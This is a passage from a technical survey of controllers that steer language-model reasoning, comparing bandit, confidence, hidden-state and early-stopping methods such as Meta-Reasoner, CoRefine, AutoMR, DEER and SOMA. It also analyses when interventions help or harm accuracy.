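For "restart", the estimate is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.34, and the bonus is 0.2 × √(1.64 ÷ 2) = 0.181. "Continue" has a good baseline, but its negative second weight lowers its estimate when the reasoning has stalled. "Backtrack" has the highest estimated reward, but the controller chooses "restart" because it has tried that action less often, so the estimate is less certain and the bonus is larger. If c were below about 0.06, the controller would choose "backtrack".

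After the reasoner acts on the strategy, the controller receives a reward r and updates its records for the chosen action alone:

A ← A + xxᵀ, b ← b + r·x, θ = A⁻¹b

Here b is a running total of the past contexts, each multiplied by the reward that followed. If the restart earns only 0.1, the estimated reward for restarting in this situation falls from 0.340 to 0.232 and its bonus falls from 0.181 to 0.134. Its score is then 0.366, so the controller will choose "backtrack" the next time the same situation occurs.

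A new action starts with A equal to the identity matrix and b equal to zero. The identity matrix makes the calculation possible before there is any data and keeps the first estimates close to zero. This is a problem for a controller that invents strategies. In the example, a new strategy would have an estimated reward of 0 and a bonus of 0.256, so it would score lower than all three existing actions, though only narrowly lower than "continue". Sui and colleagues therefore use a separate rule to get new strategies tried, exploring a newly added one with probability 1/t in round t. This probability is high at the start of a problem and falls to 10% by the tenth round.

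Li and colleagues also give a value for the constant that makes the score an upper limit on the expected reward with a chosen probability. The value is about 2.36 for 95% and never below 1. They note that a smaller value may work better in practice. Sui and colleagues use 0.2, so their bonus is a mild preference for less familiar actions and the guarantee no longer holds.

The bigger difference between the two uses is the amount of data. Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on a dataset of more than 33 million events, where it got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored the context. Sui and colleagues trained their controller on 50 Game of 24 puzzles and 30 TheoremQA questions. Their embedding model returns 1,536 numbers by default, and every action needs a weight for each number. Even if all 50 puzzles ran for the full 30 rounds, they would produce 1,500 rewards, split among all the actions.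 LinUCB can still compute scores from so little data, but it would have almost no evidence for most of the weights.

A shorter vector would help. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026) also uses a contextual bandit, to decide how an agent should use its memory of earlier tasks. Its controller reads eight numbers that summarise what the agent has retrieved, plus a constant 1, instead of the text itself. Nine weights per action are much easier to learn, provided the designer has picked the right eight numbers.

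The bandit framing also doesn't match reasoning within a single problem. As *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) explains, the standard bandit account of strategy choice treats each problem as separate. The system picks one strategy, runs it to completion, and learns only between problems. Meta-Reasoner makes up to 30 choices within one puzzle, and each choice changes the situation for the next. A restart may discard work that the judge would have credited and bring its benefit several steps later, but LinUCB evaluates it only by the next reward. This short-sightedness, which also weakens the simple value-of-computation formula, probably makes the controller restart too rarely. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning on final answers can avoid this problem.

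### The reward, and what the judge sees

The reward comes from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The appendix to *Meta-Reasoner* prints the judge's prompt, which asks for two scores between 0 and 1. C is for correctness, including whether the work is on track for a full solution, and H is for how well it follows the rules of the task. With the default settings, the reward after N steps comes to:

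R = 0.4·C + 0.4·H − 0.02·N

The judge's prompt includes the task, the reasoning so far and the number of steps. It has no field for a reference answer, so the reported accuracy does not seem to come from a judge that had access to the solutions. In the Game of 24, however, the judge hardly needs the solution because it can check a proposed answer with simple arithmetic. Long proofs and answers to open-ended questions are harder to check, so the rewards for them would be less reliable.

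The formula is also flawed because N counts every step since the start of the problem, including those taken before the controller chose the strategy being assessed. Suppose that the reasoner's first step leads to the hopeless position of 4, 10 and 22, and the judge correctly rates it as hopeless. Correctness is then 0, but H is 1 because the reasoner has broken no rules, so the reward is 0.4 − 0.02 = 0.38. Perfect work at step 26 earns only 0.8 − 0.52 = 0.28. Sui and colleagues give 0.3 as an example of the level below which the controller quickly downgrades a strategy. By that standard, the controller would downgrade the strategy that led to perfect work and keep the one that led to the hopeless position.

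This formula may not have produced the main results. Elsewhere in *Meta-Reasoner*, Sui and colleagues describe a reward with four parts: 40% for completing the objective, 30% for the quality of progress, 15% for efficiency and 15% for alignment with the strategy. They also limit the judge's output to four tokens during training, which is enough for a single number but not for the six-part reply the printed prompt requires. Anyone reproducing the system would have to guess which version to use.

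The judge also appears to work during testing as well as training, because Sui and colleagues describe filtering out weak strategies by their rewards during inference. If the controller's records carry over from one test problem to the next, its later results depend on earlier ones, so the order of the problems could affect the score.

### Which parts of Meta-Reasoner matter

With GPT-4o-mini as the reasoner, Meta-Reasoner solved 89% of the Game of 24 test puzzles. The same model solved 4% with an ordinary chain of thought. Most of that gap says little about what the controller should read, since Meta-Reasoner gets many rounds of feedback and the ordinary chain gets one attempt. Sui and colleagues' ablations, in which they remove or replace one part at a time, are more informative:

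| Version | Game of 24, GPT-4o-mini | TheoremQA, GPT-4o-mini | Game of 24, Gemini-Exp-1206 | TheoremQA, Gemini-Exp-1206 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 89% | 84.13% | 94% | 86.32% |
| Whole trace instead of a report | 85% | 79.42% | 91% | 81.78% |
| A model picks the strategy directly | 82% | 80.74% | 87% | 82.14% |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 4% | 39.46% | 11% | 43.12% |
| Bandit with five fixed strategies | 72% | 79.17% | not tested | not tested |
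| Bandit with three fixed strategies | 65% | 72.34% | not tested | not tested |

The report helped in all four comparisons, by 3 to 4.7 points. This consistency is some evidence that the report is useful, but the individual differences are small. The Game of 24 test set appears to have 100 puzzles, so the fall from 89% to 85% is four puzzles. The traces were also short, since each piece of reasoning was limited to 512 tokens. A summary of an 8,000-token trace may help more, but it may also leave out more.

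Using the bandit to choose a strategy scored 3.4 to 7 points higher than asking a language model to choose one from the report. The bandit added only 0.4 seconds to an 18-second TheoremQA problem and 0.9 seconds to a 43-second puzzle. But a bandit limited to five fixed strategies solved only 72% of the puzzles, 10 points less than a language model with no bandit. Replacing the five fixed strategies with an open menu added 17 points. On these figures, the ability to invent strategies matters more than the rule for choosing among them.

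The 17-point gain may have little to do with better control. Some of it may come from a second model helping to solve the puzzle. The model that writes new strategies is prompted to check the reasoner's facts and identify the key insights the reasoner should focus on. Unlike a general instruction such as "start again", a strategy written for a particular position can contain part of the solution.

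Another result in the same work casts doubt on the 17 points. Sui and colleagues say they tested different reward weights using the fixed bandit, with the generation of new strategies turned off. At the default weights, they report 89.0% on the Game of 24 and 84.1% on TheoremQA, the same as the full dynamic system. If that description is right, a fixed set of strategies did as well as an open one, and the 65% and 72% need some other explanation. The ablation stands if the description is wrong and the generation of new strategies was on.

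The efficiency figures have a similar problem. Sui and colleagues report that Meta-Reasoner used an average of 1,728.9 tokens with GPT-4o-mini and with each of four other models from three developers. Each competing method's average is also identical across the five models. Different models don't write answers of the same average length to a tenth of a token, so these can't be separate measurements.

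An independent test found much smaller gains. In *Searching Meta Reasoning Skeleton to Guide LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Wang and Yao (2025) rebuilt Meta-Reasoner from its published description because its code was not available. They tested it on two models with 3 billion parameters and gave every method a budget of 1,024 tokens. On four mathematics benchmarks, it beat ordinary chain of thought by 1.2 to 7.6 points. On MATH-500, it raised Llama 3.2 from 36.8% to 44.4% and Qwen2.5 from 61.6% to 65.4%. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had little reason to tune this one, and the tight budget puts a system that works in many rounds at a disadvantage. Still, their result is probably a better guide to how much such a controller helps on ordinary mathematics than the jump from 4% to 89% on a puzzle where success depends mostly on trying again.

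### Reading confidence instead of text

A controller can also work without reading text. In *CoRefine* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026), the controller reads only how confident the reasoner was while writing. The controller is a network with about 211,000 parameters, tens of thousands of times smaller than the reasoners it works with, and it decides in less than a millisecond.

Before a language model writes a token, it gives a probability to every token it could write next. Jin and colleagues take the 20 most likely and compute:

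C = −(1/20) · Σ log P(j)

P(j) is the probability of the j-th most likely token. The measure is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other 19 then have tiny probabilities and their logarithms are large negative numbers. With two tokens instead of 20, the confidence is 2.31 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.69 for probabilities of 0.5 each.

A trace of 5,000 to 20,000 tokens has one confidence value per token. Jin and colleagues divide the trace into 16 equal parts and average the values in each, so the controller reads 16 numbers. Longer inputs made its decisions worse, apparently because confidence varies too much from token to token. The controller uses the 16 numbers to choose one of three actions: halt and accept the answer, rethink the same approach, or try an alternative. If it doesn't halt, the reasoner gets a new prompt with a condensed version of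 its earlier attempts and writes a new trace.

CoRefine therefore acts between complete attempts and never interrupts one. The data suggest that confidence would be a poor guide any earlier. Jin and colleagues compared more than 20,000 right and wrong traces from two reasoners, DeepSeek-8B and Qwen3-32B:

| Reasoner and part of the trace | Average confidence, right traces | Average confidence, wrong traces |
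| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-8B, first 30% | 16.61 | 16.66 |
| DeepSeek-8B, last 30% | 17.00 | 15.51 |
| Qwen3-32B, first 30% | 17.86 | 18.31 |
| Qwen3-32B, last 30% | 17.01 | 15.81 |

In the first 30% of the trace, confidence was slightly higher in the wrong attempts than in the right ones. Zhu and colleagues found that most switches from valid to invalid reasoning happen in that stretch, although in a different and much smaller model. A controller that relied on confidence alone would tend to miss the error when it happened and detect it only near the end, after the reasoner had used most of its tokens. The two reasoners also behave differently, with Qwen's confidence falling even in right traces, so a fixed threshold would not transfer from one to the other. Jin and colleagues train a separate controller for each.

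The 16 numbers also can't show where a mistake is. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, each number is an average over 625 tokens, and none of them captures what the text means. When the controller triggers a rethink, the reasoner gets roughly the last 800 tokens of its previous attempt and has to find the mistake itself. A mistake near the beginning would be outside that window, although the condensed summary might still include it.

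Jin and colleagues considered having the controller read the text but decided against it. A text reader would have been larger and slower, and in early experiments they found words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" in both correct and incorrect traces. This overlap is a good reason not to count hedging words, but it isn't evidence against using a language model to read the argument, which they did not test.

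The controller agreed with its training labels 83% to 84% of the time, but a controller that always halted would score about 70%, because about 70% of the traces were right and carried the label "halt". Some of the other labels are partly circular. When a wrong trace had no later attempt to show what would have worked, Jin and colleagues chose between "rethink" and "alternative" using rules based on the confidence curve, such as whether it was falling or jumping about. The controller reads the same curve and can learn those rules. Jin and colleagues reply that the labels for right traces come from the known answers, and that some wrong traces do have a later attempt. This resolves the problem for the decision to halt, but only partly for the choice between "rethink" and "alternative".

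The evidence is also strongest for halting. One version of CoRefine develops several attempts in parallel. On 94 of 120 competition problems, at least half of its controller's decisions were to halt, and the answer was right on 87 of those 94 (92.6%). On the hardest contest, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, the answer was right on 16 of 20 such problems. These figures may overstate the controller's accuracy. Jin and colleagues took its training traces from 30% of the problems in the same four contests and say they kept the rest for evaluation. But the 120 problems are all the problems in those contests, so the test seems to include some the controller was trained on.

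The natural comparison for CoRefine is a vote, in which the reasoner attempts the problem 20 times and the most common answer is chosen. Across three reasoners and four contests, basic CoRefine scored between 4.6 points lower and 8.7 points higher than the vote and used 32% to 95% fewer tokens. Each contest has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Most of the differences in accuracy are therefore small, and the saving in tokens is much clearer. CoRefine doesn't always save time, because its attempts have to run one after another. In two of the eight speed comparisons, it took more than a third longer than the vote.

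A model can also be confident when it wrongly declines to answer. Jin and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B multiple-choice questions in biology and added the option "Insufficient information". Its accuracy under voting fell from 38.5% to 3.4% because it chose that option nearly every time. The models were more confident when they declined to answer than when they answered correctly, so discarding low-confidence answers made the results worse. A controller trained for this task raised Qwen's accuracy to 16.3%, still below the 20% expected from random guessing.

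### Reading the reasoner's internal representations

The controller can also read the model's hidden states, which are a richer signal than the text or the confidence scores. A hidden state is a long vector that the model computes as it processes each token and uses to predict the next one. It contains information about the meaning of the text and the model's certainty, and producing it takes no extra computation because the model has to compute it anyway.

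Zhang and colleagues' own controller, AutoMR, takes these vectors as input. It builds a graph, which they call a meta-reasoning skeleton, to plan which earlier steps each new step should draw on and how. Each node is a reasoning step, and each link from an earlier step to a later one is labelled with a strategy: move to the next step, reflect, explore, decompose, summarise, recall or answer. A chain of thought is a skeleton in which every step is linked only to the one before. A skeleton can also branch, or combine the results of two branches in one step.

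AutoMR builds the skeleton while the reasoner works. Before each new step, a small network goes back through all the earlier steps, starting with the most recent, and chooses a strategy or "no link" for each. Its input combines the average hidden state of that earlier step, a vector representing the strategies already chosen for the new step, and an average over all the reasoning so far. The chosen strategies become short phrases in the reasoner's prompt. If the network chooses "no link" every time, the reasoner stops and gives its answer. Ten steps require 55 choices, but each takes far less computation than generating text. Reinforcement learning trains the network on whether answers are right or wrong, and the reasoner stays frozen.

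AutoMR beat the rebuilt Meta-Reasoner on every benchmark, scoring 50.2% against 44.4% on MATH-500 with Llama and 69.6% against 65.4% with Qwen. It also needed much less computation, because Meta-Reasoner makes extra calls to a language model to summarise its progress. However, the two systems differ in their strategies, training and plan structure as well as their inputs, so the comparison doesn't show that hidden states are better than summaries.

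A different test isolates the value of reading the trace. Zhang and colleagues built one version of AutoMR that uses the same skeleton for every question, and another that reads the question and fixes the whole skeleton before the reasoning starts:

| What the controller reads | MATH-500, Llama | MATH-500, Qwen | Science, Llama | Science, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 37.2% | 60.2% | 37.3% | 43.9% |
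| The question | 50.0% | 66.2% | 45.7% | 47.1% |
| The question and the reasoning so far | 50.2% | 69.6% | 48.9% | 49.4% |

Letting the controller read the question added 3.2 to 12.8 points, and letting it also read the unfinished reasoning added another 0.2 to 3.4. For these small models and short traces, most of the benefit came from the question, which is available before the first step. This may not hold for long traces, where two attempts at the same question can diverge widely. Even so, it makes sense to test a controller that reads only the question before building one that also reads the reasoning.

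A controller that reads hidden states also needs its small network retrained for each new reasoner, because two models can give entirely different vectors to the same sentence. Commercial interfaces don't expose hidden states. When the controller makes a bad decision, a developer can learn little from a list of averaged numbers, but can read Meta-Reasoner's progress report to see what information the controller had.

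Zhang and colleagues also tried AutoMR on two larger reasoning models, with budgets from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. On MATH-500, it raised Qwen3-8B's score by 4.4 points at the smallest budget and 1.2 at the largest. Pangu-7B gained 1.4 points at the smallest budget and 0.2 (one question in 500) at the largest.

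## Deciding when to interrupt the reasoner

Each review uses compute and gives the controller another chance to disturb reasoning that was going well, regardless of what it reads. A developer therefore has to decide how often the controller checks the trace and how much evidence it needs before it acts.

Checking the reasoner at fixed intervals, such as every 256 tokens, is easy to implement and makes the amount of extra computation predictable, but a pause can fall in the middle of a calculation. Pausing at paragraph boundaries gives the controller complete steps to read. Wen and colleagues do this in MetaCtrl, which learns from outcomes when to intervene. However, paragraphs vary in length, so a reasoner that writes very long ones gets little supervision. Other systems, including Meta-R1, watch for particular keywords. These rules only determine when to pause. To decide whether to intervene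 at a given pause, most controllers compute a score and act when it passes a threshold.

### Stopping when a trial answer looks settled

The simplest interrupters make the reasoner answer early and check whether the answer looks final. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, built one called DEER. It pauses whenever the reasoner writes "Wait" and replaces the word with a prompt for the final answer. The reasoner then writes a trial answer of n tokens, and DEER computes its confidence:

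C = (1/n) · Σ max P(token)

For each token of the trial answer, max P is the probability of the most likely token at that position. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.92, the confidence is 0.96. That is above the usual threshold of 0.95, so DEER ends the reasoning. If the confidence is below the threshold, DEER discards the trial answer and the reasoner continues from where it left off.

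The average is less useful for long answers. In a program of 100 tokens, 95 might be routine code with probabilities near 1, and the other five might have probabilities of 0.5. The average confidence would still be about 0.975. Yang and colleagues noticed this dilution in their programming tests.

DEER shortened the traces of four distilled DeepSeek-R1 models by 30% to 43% on average and raised their accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. In the version published in 2026, Yang and colleagues report traces 19.1% to 80.1% shorter and accuracy 0.3 to 5.0 points higher across 11 models and 10 benchmarks.

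The choice of pause word also matters. With the 14-billion-parameter model, pausing at "Alternatively" instead of "Wait" divided each trace into about 10 pieces rather than 34, which left fewer chances to stop too soon. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.6%, but token savings fell from 43% to 31%. The accuracy gap is weak evidence, though, since much of it comes from two problems in each of two small contests.

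Dynasor, from the research group Hao AI Lab, checks whether the reasoner's answers agree, instead of measuring its confidence in one answer. Every 32, 64 or 128 tokens, it adds a phrase that prompts the reasoner for its current answer, then resumes the original reasoning without the phrase or the answer. It discards any answer that the reasoner follows with a word such as "wait" or "hmm", and ends the reasoning once a set number of consecutive answers agree. On the AMC 2023 problems, the reasoner typically had the right answer after 830 tokens but continued to about 2,700. Dynasor used up to 29% fewer tokens across a benchmark, with similar accuracy.

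*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) records a run that shows how agreement between trial answers can mislead. The question gives the ratio and the total of Allen's and another person's ages, and asks how old Allen will be in ten years. The right answer is 109. Trial answers after 0, 128, 256, 384, 512, 768 and 1,024 tokens were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. A rule that required two matching answers would have stopped at 128 tokens with 99, which is Allen's age now. A rule that required three would have stopped with the right answer, but only at token 1,024 of a 1,060-token trace.

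Confidence can mislead in the same way. According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, so DEER also requires them to produce the marker that ends their thinking themselves after the trial answer. On MATH-500, using confidence alone gave lower accuracy than using this marker alone.

Later tests of DEER differ on whether it lowers accuracy. With Qwen3-8B, Wen and colleagues found that it cut tokens by 32% and raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0%. Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SOMA*, found that it cut tokens by 54% and lowered average accuracy from 91.0% to 88.1%. The two averages cover different benchmarks, but both teams used MATH-500, where DEER scored 92.4% in both tests. Without DEER, the reasoner scored 92.2% in the first test and 96.2% in the second. On this benchmark, then, whether DEER appears to lower accuracy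 depends on how well the uninterrupted reasoner was set up.

A fixed token budget is a more basic baseline. Dong and colleagues count a question as lost if the reasoner answers it correctly with full reasoning but incorrectly when stopped early. They allowed each rule to lose at most 5% of questions, and set its threshold on separate calibration questions so that it would meet this limit with 95% confidence. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, rules based on a single signal, such as confidence or agreement, saved fewer tokens than a fixed budget. If a signal is sometimes high for a wrong answer, its threshold must be very strict to stay within the limit, so the rule stops few traces early. A fixed budget also saves tokens by cutting short every long trace that would have ended in a wrong answer, and these questions don't count as lost.

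Combining signals helped on some tasks. Dong and colleagues trained a small classifier on confidence, agreement, the number of tokens used so far and the frequency of words such as "wait". On two mathematics benchmarks with two Qwen3 models, it saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more than the fixed budget, but on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro it saved 4.4 to 14.3 points less.

If the software running the reasoner can reuse stored computations, pausing up to 14 times for trial answers adds only 0.8% to 7.2% to the reasoning tokens. If it has to resend the trace at each pause, the classifier's advantage on mathematics disappears once the price of a re-sent token reaches 2.6% to 7.9% of the price of a generated one. With four pauses instead of 14, one model kept the advantage on school arithmetic until a re-sent token reached 34% of that price.

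### Adding up evidence over several pauses

A rule that acts on one high score will sometimes react to a brief fluctuation. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid this with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from 1954 for detecting a lasting change in a series of measurements. At each step they measure the entropy of a trial answer, which is high when the reasoner is undecided and low when it has settled. They then compute how much more likely that value is in the settled phase of a trace than in the undecided one. The logarithm of this ratio, Z, is positive when the evidence favours the settled phase, and it feeds a running sum:

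S ← max(0, S + Z)

The controller stops the reasoning when the sum S reaches a threshold h. An isolated high value raises S, but later low values bring it down. Because S never falls below zero, a long undecided phase doesn't delay the response to a real change. If no change happens, the average wait before a false alarm is at least about eʰ steps. The delay in detecting a real change grows only in proportion to h, so raising h from 3 to 4 makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer for a modest extra delay.

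Across three reasoners and three benchmarks, this rule averaged 63.1% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for DEER and 58.7% for Dynasor at about the same number of tokens. The average without early stopping was 64.3%, so the rule lowered accuracy by 1.3 points and used about a tenth fewer tokens.

### SOMA

SOMA, the controller that Qian and colleagues built, uses a similar running sum but gets its evidence by reading the trace. The developer describes a behaviour in one sentence, and a fast model called Jev returns the probability p that the sentence is true of the reasoning so far. Jev is a commercial "System One" model, a type that gives a probability in a single quick call instead of writing text. The sentence comes with a reminder and a takeover, and Qian and colleagues wrote a set of all three for each of two problems:

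| Part | Overthinking | Unanswerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | The reasoner has a final answer and keeps checking it without stating any particular doubt | The reasoner has noticed missing or contradictory information but is still trying to give a definite answer |
| Reminder | The checks may be adding nothing; judge whether they are useful | Check once more whether the problem gives everything needed, and judge whether that check was useful |
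| Takeover | End the reasoning and have the reasoner write its answer in at most 64 tokens | State that the problem can't be answered, end the reasoning, fill in "I don't know" and have the reasoner explain why |

Both descriptions combine something that has happened with something the reasoner is still doing. Jev can check both parts in the text without knowing the right answer. Each description becomes false when the reasoner changes its behaviour, so later values of p show whether the reminder worked.

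The reasoner pauses after every 256 tokens of thinking, or at the next line break if one comes within 128 more. Jev receives the question and as much of the recent reasoning as fits into 2,048 tokens, with the reminders removed. The controller then updates its sum:

S ← max(0, S + logit p), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. The first time S rises above zero, the controller inserts the reminder and resets S to zero. From then on, S counts only evidence gathered after the reminder. If it reaches the threshold h, the controller takes over. If it returns to zero, the episode ends, and the next rise brings a new reminder. With a threshold of 1.5, a run might go as follows:

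| Pause | p | logit p | S | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.85 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.85, then reset to 0 | Reminder |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.41 | None |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.80 | Takeover |

If p had been 0.3 at the fourth pause, S would have returned to zero and the reasoner would have kept control. The threshold for reminders is deliberately low because a mistaken reminder does far less harm than a mistaken takeover.

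To choose the threshold h, Qian and colleagues compared the reasoner with and without interventions on 200 calibration problems for each task. For each of 12 thresholds from 0.25 to 12, they counted the harm L(h), the number of problems the reasoner handled correctly on its own but not under SOMA. They then chose the smallest threshold with the least harm. They needed only one run per problem to compare all the thresholds, because they inserted reminders but did not carry out takeovers, and recorded where each threshold would have triggered one.

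For overthinking, this calibration gave thresholds of 0.25 for Qwen3-8B and 1.5 for an 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For unanswerable questions, the thresholds were 4 and 3. With Qwen3-8B's overthinking threshold of 0.25, a single p of 0.57 after the reminder triggers a takeover, so SOMA hardly accumulates evidence in that case. The calibration is also fragile. The chosen thresholds spoiled between one and three problems out of 200, so one or two different outcomes could have changed the choice.

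| Measure | Qwen3-8B alone | Qwen3-8B with SOMA | Llama-8B alone | Llama-8B with SOMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overthinking: accuracy | 91.0% | 91.3% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Overthinking: tokens | 4,232 | 36% fewer | 3,386 | 16% fewer |
| Unanswerable questions: abstentions | 70.5% | 87.2% | 38.2% | 59.4% |
| Answerable questions: false abstentions | 2.4% | 8.0% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Answerable questions: accuracy | 88.7% | 84.9% | 82.4% | 80.7% |
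| Unanswerable and answerable questions: tokens | 3,837 | 32% fewer | 4,238 | 48% fewer |

On the overthinking questions, SOMA reduced token use and accuracy stayed level. More than 60% of these questions are school arithmetic from GSM8K, so the averages mostly reflect easy problems. The gains on harder benchmarks are doubtful. On 60 AIME problems, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.0%, a gain of five problems, but its traces were only 1% shorter, so early stopping probably can't explain the gain. Chance is a more likely cause, because each method answered each question only once. So are the reminders and the system prompt that SOMA adds about them. The token counts exclude Jev's computation, and Qian and colleagues didn't measure the delay from calling Jev.

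They also tested the reminder and the takeover separately, on a subset of the questions:

| Version | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B tokens | Qwen3-8B abstentions | Llama-8B accuracy | Llama-8B tokens | Llama-8B abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No controller | 93.0% | 6,745 | 72% | 85.0% | 5,299 | 36% |
| Reminders only | 93.4% | −16% | 74% | 85.7% | −3% | 32% |
| Takeovers only | 94.1% | −22% | 89% | 85.2% | −11% | 61% |
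| Both | 92.5% | −42% | 92% | 85.5% | −15% | 60% |

Reminders alone barely changed how often the models abstained. Almost all of the increase in abstentions came from takeovers, in which the controller itself fills in "I don't know". The abstention rate therefore mostly measures how often the controller steps in at the right time, and is little evidence of whether the reasoner has learned to act on its own uncertainty. Reminders were more useful against overthinking. With Qwen3-8B, reminders alone saved 16% of tokens without reducing accuracy, and adding them to takeovers nearly doubled the saving.

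On unanswerable questions, counting words that express uncertainty worked about as well as having a language model read the trace. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that stops the reasoner when such words are unusually frequent, while limiting false alarms on well-posed questions. When Qian and colleagues combined this test with SOMA's takeover text, Qwen3-8B abstained on 85.8% of unanswerable questions and 8.9% of answerable ones. The Llama model abstained on 62.7% and 5.0%, respectively. SOMA's advantage is that a developer can target a new behaviour by writing a new sentence.

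Pausing every 128 tokens instead of 256 raised Qwen3-8B's saving on overthinking from 42% to 48%, but needed 1.5 to 2 times as many calls to Jev. Pausing every 512 tokens reduced the saving to 34%, but accuracy was 94.1% instead of 92.5%. This is the same trade-off as with DEER's pause words, although Qian and colleagues didn't recalibrate the 256-token threshold for the other two intervals.

Two runs by the Llama model show why no threshold can remove all the errors. In one, the model had correctly simplified an expression to cot x and kept checking the result. SOMA took over, and the run ended after 1,120 tokens. Without SOMA, a mistake in one of the checks led the model away from the right answer, and it needed 21,665 tokens to return to it. In the other run, the model had wrongly reduced a fraction to 81/625 and was checking that. Jev gave p = 0.85, and SOMA took over and made the wrong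 answer final. If the reasoning had continued, the model would have found the inconsistency almost at once and reached the correct 243/625. Jev described both traces accurately, but a check that will find an error looks the same as an unnecessary one until it finds the error.

Adding up the logits can also overstate the evidence. Consecutive pauses are usually 256 to 384 tokens apart, but Jev reads up to 2,048 tokens each time, so in a long trace most of its input is text it has already judged. The sum still counts each judgement as new evidence. In one false refusal, Qwen3-8B had found the right factor of a polynomial, but its reasoning kept returning to the possibility that the question was missing its answer options. Five probabilities between 0.66 and 0.72 pushed the sum past a threshold of 4. Because the inputs overlap, the guarantee about false alarms that Xu and colleagues give for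 CUSUM doesn't apply to SOMA.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Whether a controller raises accuracy depends heavily on how often the reasoner succeeds without it. Suppose a controller spoils 5% of the answers that would have been right, notices 40% of the failures and repairs half of those it notices. Out of 100 problems, the result is:

| Solved without the controller | Spoiled | Failures noticed | Repaired | Net change |
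| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2.5 | 20 | 10 | +7.5 |
| 80 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 95 | 4.75 | 2 | 1 | −3.75 |

The same controller is valuable with a weak reasoner, useless with a good one and harmful with a very good one. With the very good reasoner, it would do net harm even if it noticed all five failures, because it would repair 2.5 of them and spoil 4.75 right answers. To break even while noticing 40% of failures, it would have to spoil no more than about 1% of the right answers. Upgrading the reasoner is therefore likely to make a helpful controller harmful, unless the developer also raises the threshold for interrupting.

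Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give the general rule. Let p now stand for the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r for the share of those failures that intervention repairs, and d for the share of successes that it spoils. The success rate changes by:

p · r − (1 − p) · d

This is positive only when p is greater than d / (r + d). In the example, r is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and d is 0.05, so the controller helps only if the reasoner fails on more than 20% of problems.

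Vasudev and colleagues tested this on agents, which are models that work through a task by taking actions. They trained a small model to predict failures, and when it predicted one, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Given one failing run and one successful run, the predictor rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. Yet on questions that require combining facts from several documents, the system reduced the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on the system's version. The same interventions reduced the success rate of an agent built on GLM-4.7 by at most 3.6 percentage points. The agents evidently differ in how well they perform after being interrupted, which the predictor's accuracy doesn't measure.

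The interventions did help on simulated household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed. With Qwen3-8B, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. A pilot on 50 tasks had predicted a benefit, since the agent failed on 89% of them and the break-even point was 82%, based on estimates of 12% for r and 56% for d. Such a pilot takes little compute and is worth running, but in this one only five or six of the 50 tasks succeed in a run without intervention, so the estimate of d is based on very few cases.

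Which failures a controller can repair also depends on the task. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) found that failures were repaired more often when the agent's record contained visible, correctable evidence. However, 85% of the failures with such evidence came from one benchmark, and their repair rate varied greatly across benchmarks.

The same calculation applies to SOMA's abstentions. Half the questions in that test were unanswerable, probably a far larger share than most services receive. With Qwen3-8B, SOMA handled 16.7 points more of the unanswerable questions correctly and 3.8 points fewer of the answerable ones. If both kinds of error are equally bad, SOMA does more good than harm only when at least 19% of the questions are unanswerable. For the Llama model, the figure is about 7%.

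A threshold should be calibrated on questions like those the controller will handle in use. When Dong and colleagues set stopping rules on one benchmark and used them on another, the rules lost more than the permitted 5% of questions in 18 of 44 benchmark pairs. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the losses under the limit in every pair.

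## Carrying out a backtrack, a restart or a check

When a controller intervenes, the software around the reasoner has to carry out the order by changing the reasoner's input. To backtrack, the software can either delete everything after a saved point and have the reasoner continue from there, or add a sentence prompting it to reconsider. Adding a sentence leaves the mistake in the input for every later token. Meta-Reasoner only adds sentences, and a reasoner that backtracks by itself does the same, because a model can't delete what it has written.

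The other orders have the same two versions:

| Order | When the software edits the context | When the software only adds text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backtrack | Deletes everything after a saved point | Asks the reasoner to reconsider an earlier step |
| Restart | Sends the question again with nothing else | Asks for a new approach below the failed one |
| Check | Sends the work to a separate model call and returns only the verdict | Asks the reasoner to check its work in the same trace |
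| Repair | Deletes the faulty step and everything after it, then has the reasoner rewrite them | Asks for a correction below the faulty step |
| Abstain | Ends the reasoning and returns no answer, as SOMA's takeovers do, or passes the question to another system | Tells the reasoner that it may decline to answer |

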